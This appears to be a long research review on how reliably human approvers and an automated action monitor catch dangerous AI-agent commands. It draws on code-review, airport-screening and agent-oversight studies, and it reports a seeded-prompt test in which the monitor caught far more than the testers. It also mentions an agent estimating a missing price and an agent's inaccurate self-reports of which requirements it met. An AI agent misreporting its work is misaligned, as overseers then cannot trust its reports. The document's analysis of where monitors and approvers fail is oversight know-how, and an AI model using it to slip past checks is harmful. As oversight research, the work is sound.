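In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to answer permission requests in the user's place. They recruited 205 people online to help train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, such as retrieving last year's tax details, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of their data with a tool. They could answer "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. The system predicted a person's answers by giving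 a language model that person's earlier decisions, along with confident predictions drawn from people who had answered similarly.

Its accuracy was 85.1%, meaning that it gave the same answer as the user in that share of cases. The test included 7,563 decisions, of which 5,244 were "always" and 2,319 were "never". A system that allowed everything would therefore have scored 69%. The error rates in the paper imply roughly these counts:

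| | System shares the data | System refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **User chose "never share"** | 350 | 1,970 |
| **User chose "always share"** | 4,470 | 780 |

Measured against the user's own answers, the system has a miss rate of 15.2% and a false-block rate of 14.8%, for a d′ of about 2.1. Much of its ability to tell requests apart comes from the user's history. When it had only people's demographics and their general attitudes to AI and privacy, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than allowing everything. On the 26% of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%.

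The test left out one-time answers. Across the scenarios, people chose "always" for about 34% of requests and "never" for about 11%, and wanted to be asked again for the rest, which was more than half. The 85.1% therefore applies only to requests where people were sure enough to set a permanent rule, and these are probably easier to predict.

A more basic limitation is that the system's accuracy is measured against the user's answers, whether or not the user thought about them. In a quarter of the scenarios, Wu and colleagues had the assistant ask for data that the task didn't require. They also asked participants which data they thought each task needed. When people wrongly thought the unnecessary data was needed, they shared it 78% of the time. When they recognized it as unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time and chose "always share" 17% of the time. Participants had already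 been asked questions designed to make them think about privacy, and every request carried a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

A model trained on such answers is marked right for repeating these approvals and wrong for refusing the same requests. Suppose a user would, on reflection, refuse 10 of 100 requests, but in practice refuses only 4 of those 10 and approves the other 6. A model that copies this user perfectly has 100% accuracy against the user's recorded answers, but misses 60% of the requests the user would refuse on reflection. Training on many decisions from many people could average out some random mistakes, but inattention during a long series of prompts mostly pushes people towards approving, so their mistakes look like a preference for approval.

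Accuracy can go up as users become more careless, because someone who approves everything is the easiest to predict. In the study, the system was right 98% of the time for one participant whose answers hardly varied between areas of life, and 49% for another who shared freely about travel and health but not about money. Android's rule had the same problem with the Contextuals.

Scoring the system by whether the task needs the data would keep it from copying careless approvals, but would also override people's real preferences. Participants withheld their social security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it, and few people would call that a mistake. Decisions that people made when they could see the consequences, as in the Android interviews, might be better training answers, though they are slow to collect.

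### From cookie banners to shell commands

Acceptance rates for cookie banners and licence terms are poor estimates of how often people approve a destructive command. Accepting cookies on one more website has almost no effect that a visitor will notice, and the website often profits from acceptance and designs the banner to encourage it. A programmer who approves the wrong deletion may lose a day's work, so they have much more reason to read the request. Most decisions about destructive commands also have a right answer. Nobody who asks an agent to clear out old build files wants to lose their source code, so a researcher can count misses without asking about individual preferences. Requests to share data are more like consent, because whether an agent may send a passport scan to a travel site depends on the user. For these requests, a fair test of the approver or of a monitor needs that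 user's considered preference.

People's difficulty understanding permissions probably does carry over to shell commands. Many Android users misjudged what their apps could do even with a plain-language list of permissions, and a shell command comes with no such list. Layout is likely to matter too. If pressing Enter approves a command, everyone who presses Enter just to dismiss the prompt also approves it. Making refusal the default would change their answers without making them read more carefully.

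Permanent approvals raise the same problem as Android's first answers. A programmer might permanently allow an agent to run `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, because today the agent is uploading to a test branch. If the agent uses the same command next week to overwrite the version that customers use, no prompt will appear, and any miss rate that counts only answered prompts will exclude the action.

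## Code review: how many known defects reviewers find

Most software teams use code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before they go into the product. Code review should show human approvers at their best, because the reviewers are trained, can see the whole change, and can spend minutes or hours on it. Researchers can also plant a flaw in the code and count how many reviewers find it.

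A catch in code review is better evidence that the person noticed the problem than a catch at a yes-or-no prompt, because a reviewer must point out the flaw itself and can't score by refusing everything. Reviewers can still raise their catch rate by reporting everything that looks odd, so false reports matter too, but most of the experiments give no figures for them.

### Planted flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, security researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some may have had a lower threshold for calling something a vulnerability, while others may have worked harder and reported more of both.

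Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited 146 reviewers online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays, with instructions that did not mention security. The code failed to check what users entered. The version shown to 80 reviewers was open to SQL injection because it inserted the user's text directly into a database command, which let an attacker add other commands. The version shown to the other 66 accepted negative numbers, which an employee could exploit.

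After the first review, the researchers told every reviewer that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was. Those who had missed it could look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

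The negative-number bug was no harder to fix than the SQL injection, but it was much less well known. Security textbooks routinely cover SQL injection, and many reviewers who caught it said they recognized it immediately. Approvers of agents' commands may show the same pattern. A programmer who has heard stories about `rm -rf` will probably pause at it more readily than at `python3 setup.py`.

The warning raised the total catch rate from 65% to 81% for the SQL injection and from 21% to 32% for the negative number. The warning was unusually strong, since an approver at work is never told that the next item is definitely bad. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the code a second time without a warning, so some of the gain may have come from rereading.

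Many reviewers also missed an ordinary bug in the code. Only 76 of the 146 (52%) reported a logic error in an extreme case, the sort of thing reviewers normally check for, so inattention to security can't explain why the rest missed it.

Adding reviewers would help if they missed flaws independently. A better than 90% chance of finding the flaw would then take three reviewers at a catch rate of 65%, or ten at 21%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so even ten might not be enough. An approval prompt also normally has only one approver.

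These experiments may underestimate how well people review code that matters to them. The reward for taking part was a five-dollar donation to charity, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes make people more attentive. But only 194 of the 472 people who opened the study's website went past the welcome page, and the researchers excluded those who skipped or skimmed the review, so the remaining reviewers were probably more diligent than average.

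### Telling reviewers what to look for

A second experiment tested a more realistic instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 reviewers 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website, with two planted flaws. The code wrote the user's password and email address to a log file in plain text if the database reported an error. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

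One group received no special instructions. The other three were told that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these also had to work through a checklist. The long checklist had 22 questions based on a standard industry guide, and the short one had seven, all relevant to this code. Both included questions that pointed towards the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
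|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

With both flaws and all three instructed groups combined, the catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is a very large effect for one instruction. The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability because it reports a ratio of odds. This result is better evidence than the warning in the earlier experiment, because nobody was told that the code contained a flaw and the comparison was between separate groups who each reviewed the code once.

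Nine of the uninstructed reviewers said they missed the password in the log because they had been looking for something else, including one who had concentrated on structure and readability. Five gave the same reason for missing the MD5 flaw, but ten blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, and three didn't consider such problems their responsibility. Some may have noticed a flaw and decided it wasn't worth a comment, so the instruction could have worked partly by making reviewers more willing to report what they noticed. The paper doesn't give a count of false reports, so we can't tell how many extra false alarms came with the extra catches. We also can't tell whether reviewers who concentrated on security became worse at finding ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed every other defect they knew of.

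Once reviewers knew to look for security problems, the checklists made no detectable difference, even when they were written for the code under review. Only 32 of the 76 people who used a checklist found it helpful. Similar advice, such as the five questions that the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends asking about every command, may also add little. Those questions might help someone who doesn't know what makes a command dangerous, but a single sentence saying what to watch for might help too.

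Even the instructed reviewers missed 46% of the flaws. They were close to attentive approvers of code, since they were mostly experienced, knew what to look for, and were reviewing a single short change. Those who missed the MD5 flaw despite the instruction mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. A checklist question about password protection is little help to a reviewer who thinks MD5 is safe.

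The knowledge that helped was often very specific. The only uninstructed reviewer who spotted the password in the log worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about this mistake. Two security engineers who tried out the materials beforehand found both flaws. Years of professional experience did not predict success in either experiment after the researchers accounted for other differences. In the 2021 experiment, reviewers did better if they reviewed code often or thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

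### What real reviews catch and miss

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a vulnerability with 374 that had let one through. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind the operating system of Google's Chromebook laptops. Because they were real reviews, they can show how reviewers behave when the code is their own responsibility, which experiments with planted flaws can't.

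The 58% obtained by dividing 516 by 890 is not a catch rate, because the researchers collected the catches and the misses separately. They found the catches by searching the comments on about 400,000 reviews for security-related words, then checking the results by hand. They found the misses by tracing 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. The data therefore omit catches whose comments used none of the search words, as well as vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet.

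The comparison is more useful for showing which kinds of flaw get through. These are seven of the fifteen types in the paper.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be unsafe | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel processes | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
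| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers are good at spotting flaws visible in a few lines, but bad at spotting flaws when they would need to run the code or understand a larger part of the program. Failure to check input, which the 2021 experiment also tested, was among the types of flaw that reviews missed most often.

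The method probably exaggerates the contrast. The search words included the names of several unsafe functions, such as `strcpy`, which made it easy to find cases where reviewers caught them. An unsafe call that reviewers missed would enter the data only if somebody later reported it as a security bug. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it is a bad sign for approval prompts, which usually show less context than a code review does. For example, the danger in `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` depends on an earlier step that the prompt doesn't show.

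The researchers also looked for features of a review that predicted whether reviewers would catch a vulnerability. Reviewers were more likely to miss one when the change spanned more directories. The odds of catching it were 4.6 times as high when the change was labelled as a bug fix, perhaps because the label made reviewers more suspicious. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file before also did better. The number of reviewers made no detectable difference, which is consistent with the idea that reviewers tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

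People who had done more reviews overall were less likely to catch a vulnerability. Paul and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired, had less time for each review, or not learned to recognize security flaws from ordinary reviewing. The project may also have sent its busiest reviewers the most difficult changes. We can't treat this result as evidence of habituation without knowing which explanation is right.

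Longer reviews caught more vulnerabilities, but review time included everything from submitting a change to accepting or abandoning it. A reviewer who finds a vulnerability sends the code back for repair, which makes the review longer. The catches therefore probably caused some of the extra time.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Unlike a colleague reviewing a change, an agent's user asked for the work and wants it finished. Users reject 39% of the plans that agents propose, but a rejection may just mean that the user wanted something else, so measuring how many defects users miss requires planted defects here too.

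In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first version of the code. It was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

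Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They readily noticed the visible failures, though the paper gives no percentage for these. Noticing them was almost guaranteed, because participants couldn't submit their work until the checks passed. The paper also doesn't report how often participants mistook correct code for defective code, so it gives no false-block rate.

The fix rate for silent defects varied widely between tasks. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In another, the program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a gym's timetable but also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping, and only 1 of 12 people fixed it. A different set of six tasks could easily have produced an overall rate of 20% or 60%.

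Most of the misses happened despite some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks. The researchers followed what happened next:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some additional checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
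| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways, which brings the total to 28. If we count everyone who recognized a defect, including the four who failed to fix it, the catch rate was about 45%.

The biggest loss came between the first two steps. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to reveal the problem. To expose the refund error, they needed to try a charge and then an equal refund, and see that the balance wasn't zero. In five tasks, people had the evidence on their screen and misread it.

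More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, though the groups were small. The six self-described beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at checking it.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. As with the Chromium reviews, part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. But participants who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which suggests they spent more time reading and thinking. Even 5.8 minutes is longer than people can usually spend on an approval prompt.

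### A visible failure, and how long its effect lasts

Seeing the agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. If that difference is real, a single success was enough to restore their trust.

The evidence is thin because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but overall, silent defects that came after a visible failure were caught about as often as those that came before one (40% compared with 39%). The researchers call the result suggestive.

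Feedback on people's own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do additional checks in the second half, but when they did, they recognized the defect more often. Practice could also explain the improvement, since every participant received the feedback.

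Users of an agent that rarely fails visibly would get few such reminders. Automatic checks already handle visible failures, so the approver is left with the defects that have no visible signs.

### Confidence is a poor guide

In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about 4.2 when they had fixed the defect and 4.0 when they had missed it. Seeing the results of the first three tasks barely changed this.

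Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.1 out of 5 when reviewers caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because some people rate themselves highly whatever they do. A company that asks its approvers whether they are confident in their decisions will learn very little about how many dangerous actions they miss.

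*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people catch more errors when an agent explains its work better. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, answered questions and carried out tasks on the web, leaving a record of its steps, called a trace, with explanations and screenshots.

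In the first study, participants used the agent with its original display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Many people found the trace too long and repetitive to review properly.

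The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text citing its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind was tested on different tasks, so these percentages are weak evidence about which works best. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still contain a step that went wrong, and a summary of the plan tends to omit that step.

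For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

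| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants, this could be chance. The evidence that confidence rose among people who accepted wrong answers is only slightly stronger. If the effect is real, people using the new display were most confident when they had missed the error.

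The 54% catch rate doesn't carry over directly to code or shell commands, because it comes from questions about web pages, with about five minutes for each. The reason for the misplaced confidence might still apply. The researchers based the display's green ticks on the agent's own account of which requirements it had met, so errors in that account produced incorrect ticks.

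## Airport screening: why rare threats are missed and how misses are measured on the job

In most of the code-review experiments, at least half of the work people reviewed was flawed. People who approve an agent's actions see dangerous ones far less often, and people search differently when they rarely find anything. Much of the evidence on this comes from research on airport checkpoints. Screeners there look at X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a gun or a bomb, and decide which ones to search by hand.

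### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to say whether each image in an artificial baggage-screening task contained a target. The miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

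Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment in which members of the public searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when half the bags contained one (for example, 20 threats in 40 bags) and about 40% when only 2% did (20 in 1,000). The weapons were the same in both cases and no harder to see when they were rare, so their rarity must have caused the extra misses.

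*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation for why people miss rare threats. When threats are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a threat, and they give up searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports eye-tracking evidence that supports the second part of this explanation, since people look at fewer objects per image as threats become rarer. Some misses may also be slips by people who have got used to pressing the "no target" button. An approver could fail in the same ways, by dismissing an odd-looking command, by not reading to the end of it, or by pressing Enter too soon.

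### A shifted threshold

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, mostly between a target prevalence of 2 to 5% and one of around 50%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is compatible with no change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

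The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. The researchers also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the publications didn't report enough data.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, though the estimate is imprecise. People learn how rare targets are when nearly every "no target" answer is confirmed as correct. In some recent experiments with road hazards and blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. Approvers get some feedback even though nobody marks their decisions, because each time they approve a command and nothing breaks, they have some evidence that approving is safe.

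Professional screeners shift their thresholds too. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an experiment in which 71 screeners inspected bags in two one-hour sessions several weeks apart. Half the images contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners caught a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms. They knew the prevalence in advance, but their thresholds took about 20 minutes to adjust. Telling approvers how common dangerous actions are may therefore affect them less than the prompts they see.

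The experiment also exposed a problem with d′. The screeners' d′ was higher when threats were rarer, as if they had become better at finding threats by seeing fewer of them. Buser considers this implausible and blames d′'s assumption of equal spread. A measure called d<sub>a</sub> drops this assumption:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl(z(\text{catch rate}) - s \times z(\text{false-block rate})\bigr)$$

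Here s is the spread of impressions for harmless items divided by the spread for dangerous ones. If s is 1, the formula gives d′. Buser estimated s at 0.65, so bags with threats varied more in how suspicious they looked than harmless bags did. Suppose an approver with the same s at first catches 80% of dangerous actions and refuses 10% of acceptable ones, and later catches 56% and refuses 1%. Their d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.5, but d<sub>a</sub> stays at 2.0 because only their threshold has moved. Comparing d′ between an experiment full of dangerous actions and a real workplace could therefore make the workplace approvers look more skilled than they are.

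### Threats that almost never appear

Few laboratory studies test targets that appear in less than 1% of images, because a volunteer would have to view thousands of images to see a handful of targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

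The players were not professional screeners, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognize for other reasons. Still, the gap is very large, and it depends on how often each item appeared. An approver who regularly sees dangerous deletions might stay alert to them but miss a command that sends a password to a stranger, if such a command appears only once a year.

Most remedies have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it worked by moving the threshold back.

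### Threat image projection

Airports use a similar remedy during ordinary work. Threat image projection, or TIP, is a form of seeded test, in which a known bad item appears unannounced among real ones. It works as follows:

1. The system selects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat.
2. It chooses a position and merges the threat into the image of a real passenger's bag, matching the colours and edges so that the threat appears to be inside.
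3. The screener, who doesn't know that the threat is fictitious, either clears the bag or reports it.
4. The system records the answer and immediately tells the screener that this was a test and whether they passed.

Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Under European Union rules, many airports take screeners with too low a catch rate on these tests off the job until they have retrained and passed a test, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

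TIP also trains attention. Without it, screeners would have almost nothing to find, because real bombs are so rare, and they would hardly ever learn whether they had been right. TIP gives feedback on the threats it inserts, which reminds screeners that there are threats to find. In the laboratory, by contrast, constant feedback that images are harmless makes people less willing to report threats.

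The training may not extend to every kind of threat. In the lab experiments of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searched for rare letters, and the researchers mixed in extra trials with a known target and feedback. This reduced the low-prevalence effect, but the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the extra trials. A TIP library made up mostly of gun images may therefore do little to help screeners detect bombs.

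At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fictitious threats. This probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because some of the tests were easy to spot. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had put the threat in a bag.

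Buser checked TIP against covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoints of an international airport. Over four years, the airport recorded 1.2 million TIP results and 1,194 covert tests. Screeners caught 79.5% of the covert items, a lower rate than on TIP. But screeners who did better on TIP also did better on the covert tests, so TIP is useful for comparing screeners even if it overstates everyone's detection rate.

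Comparing individual screeners takes many tests. In the first half-year, about 92 fictitious threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that repeating the measurement ranked the screeners identically. By the eighth half-year, the same reliability took 205. Screeners had got better at the tests, perhaps partly by learning the images, and their scores differed less because nearly everyone scored highly. Buser recommends regularly replacing some of the image library, for example 10% a year.

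TIP records can also show when screeners become less attentive. In a four-month field study, Buser had 22 screeners work sessions of up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their catch rate fell during a session only if they viewed many images per minute. As time went on, they also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search, which suggests that their threshold for flagging a bag was changing, as with quality-control workers late in a shift. An approver facing a rapid stream of prompts from several agents might change in the same way.

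### Tests that change what they measure

Seeded tests are meant to measure how people perform when threats are rare, but they also make threats appear more often. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's prompts is dangerous and the software adds fake dangerous requests to another 3%. The approver now sees about 31 dangerous-looking requests per 1,000 prompts instead of 1. If the company runs the tests permanently, the catch rate reflects the conditions its approvers actually work in, apart from any flaws in the fakes. If it stops after a month's trial, its approvers will probably become less careful than they were during the trial.

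Inserting very few tests avoids this but takes a long time. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a research session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed a smaller share. The difference fits the low-prevalence effect, although a research session also differs from a working day in other ways.

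### The 2015 covert tests in the United States

The best-known miss rate for airport screening is much higher than any above. In June 2015, news reports said that US checkpoints had failed 67 of 70 covert tests, a miss rate of 96%. The count appears in a headline linked from 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing*, and Government Executive's *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle* (2015) puts the rate at 95%. Both figures come from a leak. The government has classified the official results, so the miss rate rests on press reports rather than a published measurement.

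Roth (2015), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told a Senate committee that his staff had tried to carry simulated explosives and weapons through checkpoints and had found failures of both people and technology. That September, his office completed a report on its latest round of tests, which covered eight airports, according to The Washington Times (2015). Roth blamed technology, human error and the Transportation Security Administration's procedures. Roth (2016) later testified in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* that the previous summer's tests had covered both the screeners and Automated Target Recognition, the software that looks for suspicious objects in body scans.

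The 96% therefore can't be read as the share of threats that people miss when they look at X-ray images. If a body scanner fails to mark a hidden weapon, the screener may have no chance to catch it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* nevertheless cites 95% as a miss rate for baggage screeners, next to the 30% for radiologists. With 70 tests, chance alone would leave a range of about 88% to 98%, which is a smaller problem than not knowing what the tests involved. Screeners caught about four in five items in Buser's covert tests, but without details of the American tests, nobody can tell whether the American screeners were worse or their tests were harder.

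### What rarity does to a catch rate for approval prompts

The low-prevalence effect might not carry over from images to text such as the shell commands in approval prompts. The closest evidence comes from *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), which found the effect in email security, where people were more likely to let an attack through when attacks were rare. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks also makes people worse at catching the rest. They also consider how someone could exploit the effect by deliberately reducing the number of threats an opponent's operators see. A person who reviews only the actions a monitor has let through could likewise become worse at catching the dangerous ones.

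In some experiments on agents, a third or half of the actions are dangerous. The luggage experiment allows a rough estimate of how far catch rates in those experiments would fall if only 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous. Its catch rate fell from 80% to 60% as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%, which is a drop of 0.59 on the z scale, from 0.84 to 0.25.

The answer depends on how thresholds respond to prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relationship, in which each percentage point of prevalence matters equally. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic one, in which going from 1% to 0.1% matters about as much as going from 10% to 1%. For the logarithmic version, we can use the ratio of acceptable to dangerous items, which rose from 1 to 49 in the luggage experiment. If an approver catches 80% when a third of the actions are dangerous, the ratio is 2, and it rises to 999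 when 1 in 1,000 is. The new z-score is then

$$0.84 - 0.59 \times \frac{\ln(999/2)}{\ln 49} \approx -0.10$$

which corresponds to a catch rate of 46%.

| Share of dangerous actions in the experiment | Catch rate in the experiment | Estimate at 1 in 1,000, straight line | Estimate at 1 in 1,000, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| One half | 80% | 59% | 42% |

The logarithmic estimates are more believable at such low prevalence because the straight line predicts almost no change below 1%, yet the game's players did far worse there. Both sets of estimates assume that approvers adjust their thresholds as much as those volunteers did, but approvers may adjust less if they get less feedback. Both also leave out habituation, which could lower the catch rate further. The experiment would probably overstate false blocks too, because people who rarely encounter dangerous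 actions also block fewer harmless ones.

Software makers could measure the catch rate directly by seeding fake requests among an agent's real ones. The software would have to block any fake request that the user approved. The fakes would also have to fit the task at hand, because a programmer asked to approve deleting an unfamiliar folder may recognize the test, just as screeners do when they see a gun lying on a purse.

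An approver would see 100 fakes after about 3,300 prompts if 3% of prompts contained them, but only after 100,000 if the rate were 1 in 1,000, which would keep danger rare. A company with 200 approvers could reach 100 fakes at the lower rate after 500 prompts each by pooling their results. If they caught 80 of the 100, the company would know the group's catch rate to within about eight percentage points, but not which approvers were missing the most.

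## The 2026 Claude Code experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a test that inserted fake requests among approval prompts, much as airports insert fake threats into X-ray images. Each of 1,053 people saw one fake request to run a dangerous command, and 910 approved it. The test was part of Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One swapped prompt per session

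Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

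Testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's action monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Every tester faced an action that should have been stopped, so the share who approved it is a true miss rate, which click logs can't provide. The dangerous action was also rare and unannounced, as it is at work. The testers did far worse than rarity alone would predict. The luggage experiments suggested a catch rate of a little under half even when targets appeared in only 1 in 1,000 cases.

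### The tester and the monitor on the same command

Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed. The monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the monitor allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
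| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

We can work out from these counts how the two would have done together. The intervals show the uncertainty due to the limited number of sessions.

| Who has to refuse for the command to stop | Commands stopped | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | 143 | 13.6% | 11.6–15.8% |
| The monitor | 937 | 89.0% | 86.9–90.7% |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6% | 87.6–91.3% |
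| Both | 137 | 13.0% | 11.1–15.2% |

Human review would have stopped only 6 of the monitor's 116 misses, or 5.2% (interval 2.4 to 10.8%). If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 16. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands the monitor missed were probably also harder for people to recognize. The code-review studies also suggested that a second reviewer adds less when both reviewers miss the same things.

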